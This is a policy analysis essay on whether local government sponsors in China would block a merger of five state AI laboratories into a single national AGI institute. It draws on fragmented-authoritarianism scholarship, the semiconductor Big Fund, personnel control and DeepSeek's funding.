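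It is too early to tell whether the research has improved. For *Thoughts on the construction and operation management of national key laboratories*, Wu and Xu (2025) interviewed laboratory staff and partners and found clearer roles, more focused research and a wider range of hosts. They still wanted a better funding system and better coordination with national and provincial laboratories. Both work at one of the reorganised laboratories, so they are well informed but not neutral. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has been reorganising its own key laboratories since 2021. Its *Laboratories* (2025) describes that work as largely complete but gives no numbers.

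These earlier efforts differed from merging large institutions that cities have built. The central government created the key-laboratory title and could take it away, and a university that lost the title still had its professors, students and equipment. Zhejiang Lab, by contrast, had 2,200 employees and its own campus by 2023. Taking it over would mean deciding who employs those people, who owns the buildings and who pays the bills. The sums also differ, since the most that one Hong Kong laboratory can receive in a year is less than 1 per cent of what Zhejiang's provincial treasury spent on laboratories in 2023. Even so, Sun expected resistance, and warned that changes affecting the interests of departments and institutions take more persistence than those affecting individuals.

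### Semiconductors: a national fund and local rivals

In semiconductors, the central government pooled money but left the companies separate. In 2014 it set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan. The finance ministry was the largest investor, but companies owned by Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan also contributed. A second phase of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024.

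The fund mostly bought minority stakes. In 2016 it founded Yangtze Memory in Wuhan with Hubei province and the state-backed group Tsinghua Unigroup. The company became China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones. It took over an existing chipmaker in the city, and this merger of sorts was relatively easy because the assets were already in Wuhan and the local investors received shares in the larger company.

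The Big Fund did not stop cities from starting rival projects. In 2016, Hefei and Jinjiang, a small city in Fujian, each backed a new maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Jinjiang's company, Fujian Jinhua, largely stopped work after the United States cut off its supply of equipment in 2018. Hefei's company, now called CXMT, became China's main producer, and the Big Fund invested in it only after the city had carried much of the early risk. A single national project might have avoided the loss in Jinjiang, but it might also have chosen Jinhua, which at first had the stronger foreign partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC.

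Hongxin, also known as HSMC, was a much worse local investment. A district of Wuhan helped found the company in 2017 to make advanced processors, with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan. A little-known Beijing company held 90 per cent of the shares but had paid none of the capital it promised, while the district had paid for its own 10 per cent. Hongxin nevertheless hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and bought an advanced lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. It mortgaged the machine to a local bank within weeks of its arrival. In July 2020 the district admitted that the project was short of money and might stall. The district took over the company that November and dismissed the remaining staff early the next year, before the plant had produced any chips.

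The Big Fund had not invested in Hongxin, but it had no power to stop Wuhan from doing so. In October 2020, after the damage was done, the NDRC, the central planning agency, criticised companies that had entered the industry without experience, technology or skilled people, and warned that whoever supported a project would be held responsible for serious losses. This threat could make local officials more careful, but it left the choice of projects largely with them. National money did not guarantee good management either, and in 2022 the Party's anti-corruption investigators detained several senior people connected with the Big Fund.

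SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has worked with several cities at once by building plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen through separate subsidiaries. Investors owned by each city hold a minority share in the local subsidiary. SMIC runs the plants and can move engineers and know-how between them, while each city has a factory, local jobs and a stake it could later sell.

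## Would local sponsorship prevent a merger?

The laboratories could be partly merged, like SMIC, which is one company with a local stake in each plant. Local sponsors would object far more to some degrees of unification than to others.

| Degree of unification | What changes | What the sponsor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned joint tasks | A central body divides one research goal among the laboratories | Some of its researchers' time |
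| Pooled computing power | One scheduler can place work on any laboratory's machines | Priority for local users |
| Branches under one national laboratory | A headquarters directs research at every site | Much of its say over the agenda |
| Transfer of key staff and assets | Chosen teams, data and machines move to a new body | The most valuable parts of the laboratory |
| One legal institution | One body employs everyone and owns everything | The laboratory itself |

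Joint tasks and pooled computing are coordination, while transferring staff and assets or creating a single legal institution would be a merger. Branches could be either, depending mainly on whether the headquarters or the city chooses the local director. The central government could adopt these arrangements in any order. For example, it could move fifty engineers to a new project without closing any laboratory, or create a single legal institution without moving any staff.

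Local sponsors already accept milder forms of integration. For example, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reported in 2025 that the city had introduced a common labelling system for computing resources and built a platform to connect computing centres in the Yangtze Delta. The dispute about local sponsorship is therefore about branches, transfers and full legal mergers.

### The argument that sponsors would block it

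The case for thinking that local sponsorship would prevent a merger has four premises:

1. The sponsors control assets that a national project would need.
2. They would lose by giving those assets up.
3. They can resist or delay a transfer.
4. The central government would not accept the cost of overriding them.

The argument works only if all four are true. Even then, "resist or delay" covers two outcomes, and a sponsor that can only delay a merger does not prevent it.

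### Control of the assets

Sponsors have the most control over land, buildings and computers. Shenzhen is paying for Cloud Brain III, and Zhejiang has paid for a second research site at Zhejiang Lab. An AGI project would need researchers most, but sponsors have much less control over them because researchers can resign.

Several sponsors also share control with others. According to Johnson, the Ministry of Education, the science ministry and the Beijing government all back BIGAI, so two central ministries are already involved. When Guangdong launched the laboratory that became Peng Cheng, Guangzhou Daily listed eleven partners besides the lead university, including the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. Some of these partners may own equipment or employ people who work at the laboratory. If so, Shenzhen has less to withhold, but the central government would have to settle with more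 parties.

The argument that local sponsorship would prevent a merger is strongest for Zhejiang Lab, because the province created it and it apparently never gained national status. The argument is weaker for Peng Cheng, and probably for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because the central government already has a claim on any laboratory with national status.

### What the sponsors would lose

A city could lose privileged access to a laboratory in a merger. Shanghai's 2025 grants for research on large models, for instance, were open only to organizations in the city. Local companies might also lose computing time, and officials would have one fewer success to include in their annual reports.

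Yet the sponsors have spent years asking the central government to take a bigger role in their laboratories. Guangzhou's 2021 plan for research infrastructure listed winning a national laboratory first, above the four provincial laboratories the city already had. National status does not seem to end the local benefits either. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reported in 2025 that more than 80 per cent of the national key laboratories led from Shanghai directly served the city's leading and priority industries, though the city chose those categories itself and they are broad.

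Whether a merger hurts a local sponsor depends mostly on whether the people and machines stay. A city may be better off if it keeps its site and gains central money, but it is clearly worse off if its best team moves to another province. It might also be worse off if a rival city becomes the headquarters.

The central government could give branch sites to the local sponsors that would lose their laboratories in a merger, as it seems to have done in quantum research. This would be cheap because the buildings and staff are already there. But each branch would leave another group where it was, which undermines the aim of bringing people together. If every sponsor received a branch, the merged institution might amount to the same laboratories under a new name. Compensating sponsors with money would avoid this problem, but the central government would then have to pay a city for its laboratory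 as well as cover the running costs.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

Fragmented authoritarianism is the best theoretical support for the idea that local sponsors could resist a merger. According to this theory, bargaining among agencies and levels of government shapes Chinese policy, even under one-party rule. Brødsgaard traces the term to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. In *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, Lieberthal and Lampton (1992) explain how the fragmentation arose and test how far the theory applies.

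In their account, many decisions below the very top need the agreement of several bodies, none of which can give orders to the others. The reforms of the 1980s also let localities raise money outside the central budget, and those with their own money could give less weight to demands from above. Leaders became less likely to punish officials for backing a losing proposal, so officials argued harder for their own projects. These conditions led to a great deal of bargaining over resources among units that could in effect veto each other's plans.

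Official ranks still produce this kind of deadlock. Asia Society's *Provincial Leaders* (2024) explains that provincial Party secretaries and governors have the same rank as ministers. The Party secretaries of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong rank higher because they sit on the Politburo. If the science ministry alone proposed to take over a laboratory from one of these places, the theory would predict long negotiations, and the ministry might well fail.

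But under the theory, localities never had a veto over the top leaders. Lieberthal and Lampton found that even in the mid and late 1980s, when localities were gaining power, hardly anyone questioned the top leaders' right to make any decision or redistribute power. The Central Science and Technology Commission is headed by a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, which puts it very close to the top leaders. A local sponsor could therefore have something like a veto over the ministry's decisions, but not over the commission's.

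The theory also came mainly from research on economic agencies, which were the easiest for foreign scholars to interview. Chapters in the same book found much less bargaining over personnel, education and the military. Lieberthal concluded that bargaining requires at least something tangible at stake and a policy that leaves room for interpretation. A merger would meet the first condition, because the laboratories have campuses and expensive computers. The second would depend on how precisely the central government wrote the order.

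The book groups most research institutes with education, where Lynn Paine found that weak, poorly funded bodies mostly felt their way forward instead of bargaining. The AI laboratories fit that description poorly and are closer to the big investment projects over which ministries and localities bargained hardest. Weapons research gives some support to the opposite view, since Jonathan Pollack found that the need for advanced technology had strengthened central coordination there. If leaders came to see AGI mainly as a weapon, they would probably leave the sponsors less room to bargain.

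Xi Jinping has centralised policy since these studies, but it is uncertain how much bargaining remains. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, examined military-civil fusion, the policy of joining military and civilian industry. Xi made it a national strategy and has chaired a central commission for it since January 2017, but the planning agency, the regulator of state-owned companies and the military still appeared to want different things. Lim judged it too early to say whether bargaining had ended. The policy involved about a dozen entrenched defence conglomerates, which are surely harder to reorganise than five young laboratories, but the case still shows that a commission under the top leader does not quickly remove conflicting interests.

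### The power to appoint officials

The Party's control over careers is the strongest reason to doubt that sponsors would defy an order to merge. The Asia Society reports that the Party's central personnel department vets every official of deputy-ministerial rank or above. Those officials include every vice-governor and every member of a provincial Party standing committee, the group of about a dozen people who run the province. The Party will choose a new Politburo in 2027, and an official who hoped for a seat would be unwise to resist a merger order.

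The central leadership uses this power to appoint a mix of its own people and locals in the provinces. In *Loyalists, Localists, and Legibility*, Bulman and Jaros collected the career histories of all provincial standing committee members from 1996 to 2013. Officials with central ties were more common in the capital region and the cities with provincial rank, which include Beijing and Shanghai. Economically dynamic provinces tended to have more officials with local roots, because outsiders find a complex economy hard to understand and run. In a regional crisis, the leadership sent in more officials with central ties but kept some who knew the place.

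If the pattern has lasted, a merger order would meet less resistance in Beijing and Shanghai than in Guangdong and Zhejiang. However, the data are old, and appointments were becoming more centralised everywhere during the period they cover. An official's background may also matter less than the job, because a new mayor from a central ministry still has to report on the city's achievements and may defend its laboratory as hard as a mayor born there.

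### From refusal to foot-dragging

Open refusal is the least likely form of resistance, because the central leadership could easily see it and replace whoever was responsible.

Slow compliance is more plausible and harder to punish. A city could welcome the decision, set up a working group, and then ask for an equipment inventory, a valuation and detailed rules on staff pensions, most of which would be reasonable requests. In the 1992 book, Melanie Manion found that intermediaries handling retirement rules for officials treated a vague or flexible policy much like no policy at all. They were more likely to act when leaders gave clear instructions and reduced the risk of following them. Lieberthal likewise observed that compliance fell when leaders seemed hesitant or divided. Clear orders would therefore reduce delays, though the central government might not know enough about each laboratory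 to write them.

A merger could easily lose staff even with every sponsor's full support, and those departures could damage the project more than anything a mayor did. A researcher who does not want to move to another city, or to work for a new director, can join a company. The central leadership can replace a Party secretary who obstructs a merger, but it has no similar way to keep an engineer.

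The sponsoring governments would probably argue over the location of the headquarters before any order to merge. Three of them have a Party secretary or provincial superior on the Politburo, who can argue for the headquarters there without being disloyal. Zhejiang has no such seat, at least according to the Asia Society's 2024 list. A compromise might split the headquarters, for example by putting computing in Shenzhen and safety research in Shanghai. Unclear authority could then cause trouble for years. Paul Schroeder found that when the central government gave the city of Wuhan the budgetary status of a province in the 1980s, no one properly defined what powers Hubei province still had over it, so the two governments bargained endlessly.

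### Would the central government pay the price?

The top leaders could override the sponsors with little political difficulty if they agreed among themselves. The financial cost is a more serious obstacle, because someone would have to replace whatever funding the cities withdrew. Delay may be the most serious, since the leading models change every few months and a reorganisation that distracted the laboratories for a year would set them back badly.

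The leaders' willingness to push through a merger would depend on how urgent they thought the project was. Bulman and Jaros conclude that the central leadership accommodates local needs when it can and falls back on tight control when it must. A sudden American breakthrough, or a serious AI accident in China, could be enough of a crisis to make leaders force a merger. In ordinary times, they have little reason to confront five sponsors if they can get most of what they want by assigning tasks to the laboratories and having them share computers.

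So the last premise is probably true at present, because the central government could override the sponsors but would gain too little by doing so. That would change quickly if it came to believe that a single project would work much better.

### A hypothetical conversion

Suppose the Central Science and Technology Commission ordered the five laboratories to become branches of one national AGI institute headquartered in Beijing. The analysis below is based on how the laboratories are set up and is not a forecast.

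| Laboratory | Parties to settle with or overrule | Probable sticking point |
|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Compensation for a large laboratory that the province still controls |
| Peng Cheng | Guangdong, Shenzhen, partner institutions | Other users of Cloud Brain |
| BAAI | Beijing, Haidian District | Its ties to local start-ups |
| BIGAI | Beijing, two ministries, two universities | Zhu Songchun's research direction |
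| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | Separating its national and municipal identities |

A merger could begin most easily without changing who owns the assets. The laboratories could stay separate legal entities, supervised by the new institute. If the institute were instead to dissolve them and take ownership of everything, someone would have to list each building, machine, patent and debt and decide who had paid for it. At Zhejiang Lab, Alibaba might ask for something in return for its contribution.

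Payroll would be harder to leave unchanged. Each laboratory sets its own salaries at market rates, so a common scale would either raise the total cost or cut some people's pay. Several directors also have university chairs, and the institute would have to decide whether they could keep them. Anyone who moved to Beijing might lose a subsidy from Shenzhen or a subsidised flat in Shanghai. The institute could avoid much of this by letting people stay where they were, but its staff would then be spread across four cities.

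The headquarters would then want computing power. Cloud Brain II already has other users, including a research service for remote sensing and astronomy that GDToday's *Peng Cheng Laboratory unveiled Peng Cheng · Nebula System* reported in May 2023. The new institute could reserve the newer Cloud Brain III for a single training run. This would give one team a large cluster for a few months, but it would displace other users, probably including companies in Shenzhen. The machines would also stay in different cities, too far apart to work as one tightly linked cluster.

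The Party could formally settle the leadership by naming one director and one Party secretary, but the director would soon have to choose among research programmes. BIGAI's small-data approach would compete for money with large language models, and Zhu, who now runs BIGAI, would have to defend it as a department of the merged institute. Peng Cheng's communications research and Zhejiang Lab's satellites have little to do with AGI, and the merged institute would have to pay for them anyway, close them or return them to their old sponsors.

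After a merger, city governments would watch whether they kept their local benefits. Shanghai might keep funding a branch that still ran grants for the city's universities and helped local companies. If the headquarters sent the best projects elsewhere, Shanghai could pay only what it had already promised. That would not be disobedience, but it would leave the central government paying a growing share of the costs.

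After about a year, the institute would most likely have a name, a director, a shared task list and some new central money. Moving large numbers of people or changing ownership would probably take much longer. A determined leadership could go faster, especially if it chose two or three teams and ignored the rest, but it would then have a small national project and little need to merge the laboratories.

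### What a merger would leave out

Even a smooth merger would not bring in China's best AI companies, which have far more money for large models. In October 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan. That is about fifteen times the 5.31 billion yuan that Shenzhen's science bureau plans to spend on research platforms in 2026. The ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares a single fundraising round with one year's spending. Spread over four years, though, DeepSeek's money would still come to 20 billion yuan a year, almost four times Shenzhen's figure. Shenzhen also divides its money among many laboratories, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

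The announced multi-year funding plans for Zhejiang Lab and Peng Cheng are a fairer comparison. Together they totaled less than a third of DeepSeek's funding round.

The final size of DeepSeek's funding round is uncertain but seems to be well above 12 billion dollars. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, noted reports of up to 15 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put it at nearly 16 billion, with powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cited earlier reports of 105.5 billion yuan, though DeepSeek had not disclosed the amount. That figure is consistent with company records, which show the new investors holding 17.3 per cent of a company worth about 615.5 billion yuan.

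State-owned China Mobile supplied around 7.7 per cent of the new money, which would be about 8 billion yuan. That is apparently more than Shenzhen's science bureau will spend on all its research platforms this year, but it bought only about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Dina (2026) reported in June, in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of the money in the company's first outside round, which raised more than 7 billion dollars. The state has other ways to influence a Chinese company, but its shareholdings do not give it control of DeepSeek.

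A merged state institute could still have uses that a company does not, such as doing secret work, studying safety without worrying about sales, or pursuing a method that investors had given up on. But to get the most capable general model, the central government would need DeepSeek or Alibaba more than it needed any of the five laboratories.

### Chips as a separate limit

Merging laboratories also does not increase the supply of advanced chips. Yu wrote in September 2026 that the state was helping Chinese chipmakers through procurement rules and tax breaks, but that imported chips still dominated the more advanced uses. Sinolytics called chips China's most pressing weakness in the pursuit of AGI. It reported that the usable share of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips had risen from an estimated 20 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. It also reported that China was even further behind in the software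 that runs on AI chips. Its research ended in March 2025, so the production figures are probably out of date.

A central authority could ration scarce chips better by giving one team enough for a very large experiment, instead of leaving five laboratories with too few each. But the central government could also order a state-funded cluster to reserve computing time for a chosen team, or even a company, without changing who employs the researchers.

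### Is a merger desirable?

As evidence of growing central control of AGI, Johnson cites the "AI+" plan and a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate the layout of general-purpose and industry-specific models. He also connects Xi's 2018 call for breakthroughs at the frontier of AI to an April 2025 Politburo session on AI. This is good evidence that the leadership wants more say over goals, standards and computing, but much weaker evidence that it wants a single laboratory.

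Yu describes the same system as "managed pluralism". The state provides energy, computing centres, training and protected demand for Chinese chips, then lets companies and local governments compete. In Yu's account, this variety lets the central government see what works before backing it more heavily. A Xinhua article, 闫's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), similarly describes China's AI industry as "locally tailored but nationally coordinated". State media would be unlikely to call the system badly coordinated, so the description is better evidence of what the leadership wants than of what it has achieved.

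Johnson and Yu disagree less than their labels suggest, because a government can set AGI as a goal, control the supply of chips and still want several teams to pursue that goal. They differ on what the leadership would do if one team moved far ahead. Johnson's account suggests that it would take closer control of that team, while Yu's suggests that it would keep the competition going.

*America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) gives a more general reason to avoid a single project. Li Yan directs a technology and security institute at a Chinese state think tank. The Genesis Mission is an American programme to combine government data, computers and laboratories for AI-assisted science, and American officials had compared it to the Manhattan Project. Li replies that the Manhattan Project had one wartime goal and a defined set of physics and engineering problems, so concentrating resources could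 produce a single decisive breakthrough. Li argues that AI improves through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power, that much of its value comes from wide use, and that nobody running a central platform can know in advance which direction will succeed. Li also doubts that agencies, universities and companies would readily share their best data and intellectual property.

Li was criticising an American rival and never applied the argument to China, but most of it applies there too. The difficulty of getting institutions to share fits the Chinese laboratories especially well. The claim about unpredictability is less convincing for a country trying to catch up, because American companies have already shown that some methods work, an advantage China's bomb programme also had. Li also pointed to DeepSeek as proof that progress does not depend only on computing power. Less than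 a year later, DeepSeek was raising billions of dollars, which suggests that good ideas have not removed the need for very large resources.

The strongest argument for concentration therefore concerns money and chips, but the state laboratories have relatively little of either, so it is not a reason to merge them. If the central government decided on a single AGI project, it would do better to build it around a leading company and bring in selected state researchers. Zhejiang, whose own laboratory apparently did not get national status, would have a good claim to host the project because DeepSeek and Alibaba are both in Hangzhou. Liang's control of DeepSeek would then be a bigger obstacle than any city's attachment to its laboratory.
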